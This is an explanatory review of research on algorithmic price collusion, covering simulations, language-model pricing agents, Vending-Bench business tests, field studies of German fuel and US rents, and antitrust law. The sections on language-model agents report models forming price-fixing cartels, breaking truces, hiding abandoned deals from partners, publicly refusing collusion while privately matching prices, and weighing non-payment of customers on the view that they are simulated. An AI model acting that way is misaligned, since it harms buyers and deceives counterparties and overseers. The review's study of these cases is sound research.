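Calvano and colleagues accept that such cases exist but deny that their own 2020 results are among them. To test this, they ran programs in the kind of market Asker and colleagues had used, with a cost of $1 and a monopoly price of $2, and compared two ways of exploring. One group started with inflated estimates and tried other prices only because each price it tried fell short of its estimate. The other started with neutral estimates and explored at random, as in the 2020 experiments.

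Among programs without memory, those with inflated estimates again settled on high prices, while those that explored at random almost always settled at about $1.07, the lowest available price above cost. The same difference appeared when the programs remembered last period's prices but gave little weight to future profits (a low discount factor). As Calvano and colleagues raised the discount factor, the programs that explored at random charged more and eventually earned over 80 percent of monopoly profit. When one of these programs was forced to cut its price, its rivals punished the cut. The programs with inflated estimates charged high prices even with a discount factor near zero, but did not punish cuts then.

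This is good evidence that the mistakes Asker and colleagues found don't explain all the high prices in the simulations. If programs that explored at random were bad at finding profitable price cuts, they should have missed them in markets without punishment too. Asker and colleagues had been sceptical of random exploration because it only partly lowered prices in their tests. Even when programs were still choosing at random about 40 percent of the time after 10,000 periods, the median final price was $4.15. But those tests added random exploration to inflated starting estimates, and Calvano and colleagues report that prices get closer to cost as programs rely more on random exploration relative to those estimates.

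Calvano and colleagues raise two further objections to the claim that synchronous learning solves the problem of collusion. First, a program can calculate what other prices would have earned only if someone gives it information about the market, so it no longer learns entirely by itself. Second, the synchronous programs of Asker and colleagues assumed that rivals would price competitively, which should have made collusion harder to learn, yet prices stayed high when the programs gave heavy weight to future profits.

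Calvano and colleagues cite work by Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin showing that the programs from the 2020 experiments respond to a rival's price increase much as they do to a price cut, by lowering their own price. This is hard to explain as learned punishment, because a seller has no need to deter a rival from charging more. Calvano and colleagues reply that Friedman's rule also punishes any departure from the agreed price, upwards or downwards, so the behaviour still counts as genuine collusion. But they admit it is puzzling that programs learn this by trial and error.

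### Settings that no firm would use

Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel grant that Q-learning programs can learn collusive strategies, but doubt that this could happen in a real market. They argue in *Artificial Collusion* that the learning takes too long and depends on an unlikely degree of coordination. The sellers must commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same settings and the same list of possible prices. They must also keep using it, even though the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried did better. The researchers think sellers who coordinated this closely would probably have made an explicit cartel agreement.

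Some of the other researchers' results support this. Asker and colleagues trained programs in a simulated market where the cost was $2 and the monopoly price $10, then matched programs from different training runs and recorded the first 10,000 periods. In the asynchronous case, the average price fell from $9.08 in training to about $4.70 with learning switched off, and to between $4.76 and $6.29 with learning left on, depending on the starting conditions. A firm that installed such a program could therefore expect prices well above cost, but far below those reached in simulated training.

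Some of den Boer and colleagues' conditions are easier to meet than they sound. In the 2020 experiments, sellers with very different costs still colluded. Sellers who buy software from the same supplier might also end up with the same algorithm and settings without agreeing on anything.

It is also unclear whether a seller would gain by abandoning a naive program. Asker and colleagues find that prices in their market without punishment stay high only if both sellers use asynchronous learning. If either switches to synchronous learning, both end up at the competitive price, so a seller never gains by switching, whatever its rival uses. This result differs from that of *Artificial Collusion* because the two works consider different alternatives to the naive program. A rule that drives both prices down to cost cannot earn more than Q-learning, but a rule that exploits a rival's high price can,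 as the deep-learning programs of Deng and colleagues did when they undercut table-based ones.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can arise without either threats or a failure to maximise profit. Both sides have so far assumed that one or the other is necessary. In the paper's model, one seller, the learner, installs a pricing program and leaves it running. Another seller, the optimizer, then chooses the strategy that earns the most against that program. The products are identical and cost nothing to supply, buyers always buy one unit in total, and the highest possible price is $1. Competition would bring the price close to zero.

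The learner's program has a property called no regret, which means that over a long period it earns on average almost as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. Many standard learning methods have this property, and it seems reasonable for a seller to want it.

If the optimizer charged $0.99 every day, the learner would soon find that $0.98 wins every sale. The optimizer does better by drawing its price at random from a fixed distribution. Suppose it never charges less than $0.37, and the chance that its price exceeds any higher amount p, below the maximum, is 0.37/p. The learner then makes the sale 74 percent of the time if it charges $0.50, and 37 percent of the time if it charges just under $1. Either way, it earns 37 cents on average. Every price in the range is equally good for the learner, so a slight change to the distribution is enough to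 make the highest price its best choice.

The learner then settles near $1. The optimizer makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and it also earns about 37 cents a period. Buyers pay about 74 cents on average (exactly 2/e of the monopoly price). Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove only that the average price is at least some fixed fraction of the monopoly price, but their numerical results suggest that the optimizer can always raise it to at least 2/e of the monopoly price.

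Neither seller is making a mistake. The learner is charging the best price against a rival whose prices never respond to anything. The learner's program may also meet a stricter condition called no swap regret, which means that the learner could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. In that case, the optimizer cannot do better with any other strategy, including one that reacts to the learner. The two programs are then in equilibrium, since neither seller would gain by switching to a different program.

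The learner's program contains no instruction to punish the optimizer, but its response to being undercut could still be seen as a threat. The optimizer doesn't undercut the learner every day because the learner's price would fall in response, much as the prospect of a rival's retaliation deters a price cut in ordinary collusion. However, the learner would adjust to a change in demand in the same way, so a rule against threats would have to prohibit ordinary learning from experience to cover this case.

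Earlier work established that average prices become competitive if two sellers both use programs with no swap regret, and some researchers have proposed this condition as a test for regulators. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can stay high if only one seller meets it. Their model is limited to two sellers, fixed total demand and a learner that keeps the same program while the optimizer adapts to it. But the optimizer does not need a perfect strategy, because prices end up high as long as it does at least as well as it would by pricing at random.

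### Why the cause matters

A shopper who pays $1.78 instead of $1.47 loses 31 cents whether the programs learned to punish each other or learned poorly. But the cause matters for predicting what better software will do. If high prices come from poor learning, they should fall as programs explore more and use more of what they observe. If they come from reward and punishment, a better program may learn to collude sooner.

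Poor learning and learned punishment also call for different remedies. Asker and colleagues favour addressing poor learning with programs that include a model of demand and estimate what other prices would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza suggest that marketplace operators could supply the feedback programs need to make these estimates. Abada and Lambin propose that a regulator either require programs to learn separately or intervene while they are learning. Sellers may not adopt such improvements voluntarily, because poor learning can be profitable when rivals' programs also learn poorly. The obvious steps against learned punishment are to make programs put less weight on future profits and to limit what they can record about rivals' prices.

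A remedy for one cause can make the other worse. Hiding rivals' prices can weaken punishment, but it also removes information a program needs to work out what a different price would have earned. Random exploration breaks up correlated experiments, but the programs of Calvano and colleagues also learned to punish through it.

A regulator may face both causes in the same kind of market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market in which learning programs replaced informed speculators. The programs sustained collusive profits through two mechanisms, which arose under different conditions.

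## Do language-model agents collude when they run businesses?

Q-learning is slow to train, which is one of the main reasons to doubt that firms would use it to set prices. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, avoid this problem because their developers have already trained them on huge amounts of text, including textbook accounts of competition. A shop owner can describe the business in plain English and ask for a price the same day.

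### How a language model sets a price

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The competitive price in that market is about $1.47, and the monopoly price is just over $1.92.

In each period, each seller's model receives a text containing its goal, the cost of a unit, a warning against very high prices, a record of the last 100 periods, and its own notes from the previous period. The record shows both sellers' prices but only the model's own sales and profits. The model replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price. The text does not include the demand formula or identify the rival as a person or a program, and the two sellers cannot exchange messages.

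The model's weights stay fixed while the market runs, so it adapts only through changes in the text it reads. Its notes are its only memory of anything older than 100 periods. When Fish and colleagues had a single model run a monopoly, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with notes, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased the notes after every period.

The main experiment used GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably priced well as a monopolist. Each run lasted 300 periods, which would be less than a year if prices were set daily.

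### Two ways of asking for profit

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, called here the profit wording and the sales wording. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The profit wording also told the model not to do anything to "undermine profitability". The sales wording encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and stated that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. The researchers ran each version 21 times, with both sellers using the same wording.

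Prices ended up above the competitive level with both wordings. With the sales wording, they averaged $1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway to the monopoly price, and the sellers captured about 55 percent of the extra profit available from collusion. With the profit wording, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to a monopolist's. When Fish and colleagues asked models with the profit wording whether undercutting a competitor sells more, they consistently answered yes, so the extra fact in the sales wording doesn't explain the gap.

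Small hints also affected profits in auctions where two models bid repeatedly for an item they valued equally. Models that had read that lower bids mean lower payments each earned an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 percent for models that had read that higher bids win more often.

Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-wording experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72, still well above the competitive level. The sellers captured about 43 percent of the extra profit from collusion, less than GPT-4 had.

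In another test they told GPT-4 that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory, impatience undermines collusion, but the average price fell only from $1.689 to $1.685. This is a weak test of the theory, because a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers to receive profit sooner and can still sustain the monopoly price. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stronger instruction in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They told two models to care only about the current period's profit, and prices fell to roughly the competitive level.

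### Do the models hold back to avoid price wars?

Because the models write down their plans, researchers can look for the reasoning behind a high price. Fish and colleagues split GPT-4's plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 percent of those came from models given the profit wording.

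A model's written reason may not be the real cause of its decision, so Fish and colleagues tested whether changing a model's written plans changed its prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced one model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of about 4 cents. Replacing the plans with a sentence about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. Since they erased the notes in both cases, the erasure alone cannot explain the opposite effects.

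The experiment shows that models act on such plans when they have them, but fewer than 3 sentences in 1,000 mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the risk of price wars influences the models' pricing more than these few mentions suggest. The sentence about avoiding price wars raised prices by 6 cents with the sales wording but only 2 cents with the profit wording, as if models with the profit wording were already taking price wars into account.

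There is less evidence that the models punish price cuts. When one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own in the next period by about 1 cent with the profit wording and about a fifth of a cent with the sales wording. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs, by contrast, responded to a price cut with a larger one. Even a seller that wasn't trying to punish its rival would lower its price somewhat after a rival's cut, because that is the most profitable reply. The models' plans therefore resemble the textbook theory of collusion more closely than their prices do.

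### Dividing the market

Rivals can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms, each run by a copy of the same language model, decide how much of two products to make. One firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. Each product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity the two firms made of it. The models saw the last 15 rounds and kept notes, but could not communicate with each other.

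If both firms make both products and each maximizes its own profit given what the other does, each product sells for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800 a round. A firm that broke this arrangement by making 20 units of its rival's product would earn an extra 200 a round until the rival responded. If the rival responded by competing permanently, a discount factor of about 0.36 would be enough to deter the firm from doing this.

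In a run with GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as representative, the firms divided the products completely, and neither returned to a market it had left. Buyers received about 73 percent of the benefit they would have had under competition, compared with the 67 percent they would have received under full monopoly pricing.

Some specialisation is efficient when each firm is better at making one product, so a divided market alone is not evidence of harm. But GPT-4.1 also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, where specialising saves almost nothing. Lin and colleagues tested six models. Many of them divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

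### Mixing different agents

These experiments mostly paired identical agents, but real competitors may use different software, data and instructions. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level when one seller used the profit wording and the other the sales wording. The seller with the sales wording charged less and earned more.

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers more widely, using versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model whose inner workings are public. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. In the table, a "patient" model is one they told to value future profits.

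| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient model, one that ignores the future | 10% |
| Two patient models, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
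| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The language models paired with Q-learning programs never settled into stable high prices. One model wrote that it was holding its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program kept changing its price, and the model eventually cut its own. A difference in size between two language models did not prevent stable high prices. The larger model held a fairly steady price, and the smaller one followed it after several hundred periods.

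Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, but their smaller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini only partially supports this. Two patient copies of the model charged 57 percent above the competitive price. That markup fell to 36 percent when one copy ignored the future, and to 42 percent when one could not see its rival's prices. Even then, buyers paid more than in any of the DeepSeek experiments with two sellers.

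High prices also don't always mean skilful collusion. The two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged about $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92. At that price, so few shoppers buy that each seller earns only about 7 percent more than it would under competition.

### Competing vending machines

The pricing experiments show that language models can reach high prices without communicating. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs, which tests how AI models run businesses, based Arena on a single-player simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player game, which includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds.

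Anthropic reproduces Arena's instructions in its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions tell each model to maximise its profits relative to its competitors' and warn that all but the most profitable will be shut down after a year.

In a test that Andon Labs published in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. According to a summary on the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" The four models came from three companies, so using different developers' models is not enough to prevent a cartel.

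Later models differed in how willing they were to fix prices. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models had. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described five Arena runs with Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one case Fable 5 wrote, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant", and went ahead.

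In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference is suggestive, but with so few runs it could be due to chance. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this explains only part of the difference, because it also tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email.

Many of these agreements did not last. In July, Andon Labs tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, describes how Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 when all three were paying $1.50 a bottle. Once the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, which made it the cheapest seller. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1.

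It is unclear whether price-fixing was profitable. Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals in Arena. Sol won the July test, according to TechRepublic, even though it paid customers $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid $8.54. Arena results also depend on purchasing, refunds and luck, so they can't be used to work out how much any agreement earned. An agreement could also hurt a model that kept to it. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi for a week, during which both of Kimi's rivals undercut it.

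Arena's instructions probably make cartels less stable than they would be in a real market. A firm that wants to maximize its own profit gains when every seller raises its price, but a model that has to outperform its rivals gains nothing if all their profits rise equally. It gains a lot by persuading its rivals to charge more and then undercutting them. Because this goal rewards breaking truces, the broken truces in Arena are weak evidence of how long agents would keep an agreement if their owners cared only about their own profits.

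The models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer on the grounds that customers were part of the simulation. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that AI models can reliably tell a test from real business.

### Telling the agents not to collude

Keppo and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, telling the models to avoid collusion without explaining how. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers that had charged $2.31 then charged about $1.04, barely above their cost of $1. The result comes from only five runs per condition, and it does not show that the instruction restored normal competition, because the competitive price is $1.47 and at $1.04 each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit. The instruction produced a price close to the competitive one, $1.44,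 only when one seller could not see the other's past prices.

A firm would have little reason to give an instruction that costs it most of its profit. Keppo and colleagues add that a regulator currently has no practical way to check whether a firm has given it. The instruction they tested was to avoid collusion rather than to obey competition law, which allows a firm to charge high prices if it sets them independently.

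Models that know the law do not necessarily follow it. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later proposed minimum prices and a division of products. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". The instructions that Anthropic reproduces for Arena contain no rule about competition law, so these cases do not show whether the models would disobey an explicit order to comply with it.

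An agent can also refuse an agreement and still avoid competing. In one simulation, according to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 rejected an invitation to join a cartel, writing that it "can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", but privately planned to match its competitors' prices. US law generally permits this kind of parallel pricing by human sellers. An instruction to obey the law might therefore stop agents from emailing each other about prices but not make those prices competitive.

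A shop owner also can't find out by asking the model whether it will collude. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether using it to set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers. The reply was no, with an explanation that such conduct is illegal.

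## Have pricing algorithms raised prices in real markets?

In a simulated market, researchers know each seller's costs, the competitive price and which program sets each price, but in a real market they usually have to infer all of this from the prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "now substantial", while Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, describe research on whether algorithmic collusion occurs in practice as "notably sparse". Both can be right, because a program can raise prices without colluding.

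### Finding the German stations that used software

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government agency. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers looked for structural breaks, which are abrupt and lasting changes in how a station set its prices.

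In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues tracked how many times per day each gas station changed its price, the average size of the changes, and how quickly the station reacted to a rival. For each measure, they tested every week in a long window for a break and picked the week with the statistically strongest one. A single break could have many causes, so they counted a station as having adopted pricing software only if at least two measures broke within four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when the software was supposed to have arrived.

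This method could count collusion as software adoption, since two managers who began to coordinate by hand might also start reacting to each other faster and more often. The version that the journal accepted is less exposed to this problem because two of its four measures, the response to crude oil prices and the response to local weather, have little to do with what a rival is doing. The other two are the number of daily price changes and the speed of reaction to rivals, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers. About 20 percent of stations counted as adopters under this version.

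### Headquarters and stations without rivals

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they have better managers or face changing local conditions. Assad and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but has no other link to its margin (here, the retail price minus the wholesale price). They chose adoption by the headquarters of the station's brand, which can subsidise software and train staff, and is unlikely to decide based on conditions at one station. They couldn't observe headquarters' decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that appeared to have adopted. The instrument would fail if a brand changed its pricing policy in some other way at the same time.

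Even if the software raised margins, it may have done so by predicting demand or wholesale prices better, rather than by weakening competition. Stations with no rival in their postcode help test this explanation, because they can benefit from better predictions but have no local rival to collude with. In the 2021 draft, margins rose after adoption only at stations with rivals. At stations without rivals, average margins did not change significantly, and the highest prices fell.

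In markets with two stations, margins stayed the same when only one station adopted pricing software, but rose sharply when both did. If the software had simply made stations better managed, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too.

The estimates changed as the researchers revised the study. In their 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated the increase at 9 percent for stations with rivals and 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms.

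| Version | Increase in margins after adoption | Increase where every station adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9% (stations with rivals) | 28% (two-station markets) |
| January 2021 draft | 9% (all adopters) | 38% (two-station markets) |
| Accepted journal version, as summarised in 2023 | 15% (all adopters) | Almost 40% (two- or three-station markets) |

MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), an announcement of a talk by Ershov, gives 30 percent for two- and three-station markets. The exact size is therefore less certain than the pattern, which held in every revision. In the 2021 draft, prices rose by 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, or about €2 on a 50-litre tank.

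German fuel margins also change for reasons unrelated to software, so comparing margins before and after 2017 would prove little. ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* reports that margins rose by 6 cents a litre around April 1, 2026, when a new pricing rule was introduced. That is more than the 3.2 cents that the 38 percent figure represents. Assad and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing stations that adopted the software with other stations over the same period.

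### The year before margins rose

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still uses the 2020 figures and concludes that they "strongly suggest that the algorithms adapted their pricing strategies to collude". Higher margins alone do not support such a strong conclusion. The timing of the increase and the stations' behavior at that time are better evidence for it.

In the 2021 draft, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. If better forecasts were the cause, margins should have risen within weeks. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations also took a long time to reach high prices. Over the same period, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and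 colleagues infer that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

A year is very short compared with those simulations. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would make about 7,300 changes in a year, while Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed about 850,000 periods. Commercial programs might need fewer because they first train on past data and may use faster methods. But station managers learn too, and may have taken months to trust the software or to notice that price cuts no longer won customers. Most stations adopted the software in mid-2017 and the draft's data end in December 2018, so the evidence would cover only about six months of higher margins for a typical pair.

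A station that follows a rival's price cut is not necessarily punishing the rival either. Clark and Ershov call the response "somewhat analogous" to punishment or to price matching, which German stations had used before. Shell introduced a price-matching guarantee for its loyalty-card holders on May 27, 2015, two years before the new software became widely available. Cabral, Dürr and colleagues found that within weeks stations made a series of attempts at what was arguably tacit collusion, typically by raising prices by 3 cents at around noon.

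The study also does not show which software each station used. Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose software was widely adopted in Germany. If both stations in a market bought from the same supplier, its software might have coordinated their prices through a shared pricing rule or pooled data, and the programs would not have needed to learn to collude. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities conduct a census of petrol-pricing software to help distinguish these cases. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands.

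### Rents in the United States

Calder-Wang and Kim used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to identify which property managers used which pricing software. They matched this information with annual rents and occupancy for 37,216 apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. The two dominant products were RealPage's YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017.

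Such software could help each landlord respond faster to changes in demand. It could also recommend the rents that maximise the combined profit of all its users, which Calder-Wang and Kim call coordination. These possibilities lead to different predictions.

| Comparison | If the software improves response to demand | If it coordinates rents |
|---|---|---|
| Users against other landlords in a recession | Lower rents, fewer vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |
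| Users against other landlords in a boom | Higher rents, more vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |
| Users with many fellow users nearby against users with few | Rents and occupancy both higher, or both lower | Higher rents, more vacancies |

Landlords who used pricing software charged less than other landlords and filled more apartments during the recession of 2008 to 2010, but charged more and had more vacancies than others during the recovery. This is strong evidence that the software helped landlords respond better to demand, but it cannot rule out that the software also helped them coordinate.

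Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies, as they would if they were coordinating. The share of buildings using the other company's product made no significant difference. However, higher running costs in those neighbourhoods could also have raised rents and left more apartments empty.

Estimates of renters' demand in ten cities help separate the effect of coordination on rents from the effect of costs. A typical building that raises its rent by 1 percent loses about 3.3 percent of its demand. If all the buildings in the data raise rents by 1 percent, they lose only about 1.3 percent, because renters have fewer cheaper alternatives. Landlords who set rents jointly can therefore charge a larger markup over cost than landlords who set them independently.

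Calder-Wang and Kim compared theories of how landlords set rents. Each theory implies a markup, and subtracting it from the observed rent gives an implied cost. If the theory is right, the unexplained part of that cost should be unrelated to anything that affects markups but not costs, such as how closely competing buildings resemble one another. For 2009 to 2017, joint profit maximisation among users of the same software came closer to meeting this condition than the alternative, with test scores of 2.67 for LRO and 2.93 for RealPage, both above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups, and the test of full coordination across the merged company in 2018 and 2019 was inconclusive.

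Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised the rent of each affected apartment by an average of $25 a month in 2019. They put the national total for 4.2 million apartments at $1.5 billion a year, although their monthly total of $105 million comes to about $1.26 billion a year.

In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a larger estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*. It put the cost to renters at $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The council relied on Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier work to assume that landlords using the software coordinated, then calculated how much that would cost renters. Its estimate is therefore not independent evidence of coordination.

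In an appendix, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated the users' market power from two figures in a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim. A 1 percent rent increase reduces demand by 4.79 percent if a single building makes it, but by only 1.93 percent if all buildings do. For each group of users, the council chose a number between these based on the software's share of local apartments. With a 20 percent share, the number is about 4.2, which in the standard pricing formula implies rents about 3.7 percent higher than if each building set its own. The same calculation with the 2026 demand estimates gives about 6.4 percent, so the result depends heavily on how sensitive renters are to price.

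Even Calder-Wang and Kim's test shows only that rents fit a model of joint profit maximisation, not why they fit it. RealPage, which the US Justice Department sued in 2024, might have programmed its software to maximise users' combined profit, or the software might have learned to do so. The software might also have underestimated how many renters would leave for a competitor, much as the programs in Hansen and colleagues' simulations did. Rents also depend on landlords, who reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the software's recommendations.

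Pricing software might also leave apartments empty without coordinating anything, if it accounts for future rents. An article published by PYMNTS, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, points out that a landlord who rents an apartment today gives up the chance to rent it for more later. Calder-Wang and Kim's model leaves out this tradeoff, which they consider less important for long leases than for hotel rooms or flights.

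The software may also raise rents by giving landlords better information about the market. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a way to identify rents too high for any such information to explain. Landlords could sustain those rents only by deterring one another from undercutting.

### Online shops that reprice faster than their rivals

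A program can raise prices even if it neither learns nor colludes. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed for $24 million. The same kind of automatic reaction can also raise prices that people do pay.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online retailers that reprice at different speeds. Their 2019 draft describes the data as hourly prices for over-the-counter drugs at five large retailers. Some retailers updated their prices weekly, some daily and some within an hour. In a letter to the UK competition regulator, they report that the faster retailers reacted to slower rivals' price changes and charged substantially less.

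Fast repricing can hurt shoppers by giving slower rivals less reason to keep prices low. A retailer that can change its price only once a week has little reason to cut it if a rival will respond within the hour. It also has less to lose from raising its price, because the rival will then raise its own somewhat.

The market that Hansen and colleagues simulated, where the competitive price is $0.40, shows how this works. If the slow seller raises its price by 10 cents and its fast rival does nothing, the slow seller loses 0.09 units of sales. But the fast rival's most profitable response is to raise its own price by about 3 cents, which reduces the loss to 0.07. The slow seller therefore does best by charging about $0.46, and the fast one by charging about $0.42. The fast seller is cheaper, as in the drug data, but both charge more than $0.40. Both also earn more than they would at that price,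 and the fast seller gets most of the gain.

The fast seller charges its most profitable price after seeing its rival's. Neither seller is punishing the other or giving up profit today to get higher prices later. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, treat the resulting harm as distinct from collusion and attribute it to standard features of widely used algorithms, including those at Amazon and Walmart.

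### Comparing field data with simulations

The German results resemble the simulations of learned collusion in that the software raised margins only where every competing station used it. Calvano and colleagues' programs earned most of the profit available from collusion when playing against the programs they had trained with, but much less at first against unfamiliar ones. Faster repricing explains the German pattern less well, because in Brown and MacKay's model one fast seller is enough to raise prices. However, the German study might have missed a small effect in markets with a single adopter, and petrol stations that change prices by hand can already do so several times a day.

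The resemblance is weaker in how sellers respond to each other. German stations became more likely to follow rivals' price cuts but not their price increases, whereas the simulated programs that Epivent and Lambin studied lowered their prices in response to both. Price matching fits the German behaviour at least as well as the strategies those programs learned do.

Calvano and colleagues could force one program to cut its price and watch the other respond. Nobody has done this with the German stations, where a rival may follow a station's price cut only because wholesale petrol has become cheaper for both. Shared costs can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because they should also have made stations follow each other's increases more often.

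Without such an experiment, field data cannot establish that programs learned to collude by themselves. The German margins could come from a shared supplier or from managers who learned to avoid price wars, and the rents could come from software designed to maximise landlords' combined profit. Simulations rule out these explanations because the researchers choose the programs and give them no way to communicate, but they cannot show that commercial software behaves the same way. Clark and Ershov propose that regulators test companies' pricing software in simulated markets to see how it responds to a rival's price cut. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that authorities use tests like theirs to decide when to investigate, and then demand access to the algorithm.

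## When does the law treat algorithmic pricing as a cartel?

Researchers can show that software raised rents without knowing why, but a US court cannot hold anyone liable for price fixing without finding an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts in restraint of trade. Every contract restrains somebody, so a literal reading would outlaw ordinary business, and in 1911 the Supreme Court limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to prove both that the defendants made an agreement and that it was unreasonable.

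### Two ways to judge an agreement

Under the per se rule, competitors who agree to fix prices or divide markets cannot defend the agreement by giving reasons for it, such as that their prices were fair. Judges accept the rule because such agreements almost always raise prices and reduce output, so a full inquiry would rarely change the result. The agreement itself is the offence, even if the parties do not always keep to it. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, and victims can recover three times their losses.

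For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff first shows harm. The defendant can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it. Only benefits to competition count, as the Supreme Court held in 1978 when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

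The test often depends on who agreed with whom. If two landlords agree on a rent, their agreement is horizontal and illegal per se. A landlord who licenses pricing software from a vendor has made a vertical agreement, between firms at different stages of supply, and the rule of reason applies. Much of the litigation over pricing software is about whether the landlords or hotels that use it have an agreement with each other or only separate agreements with the vendor.

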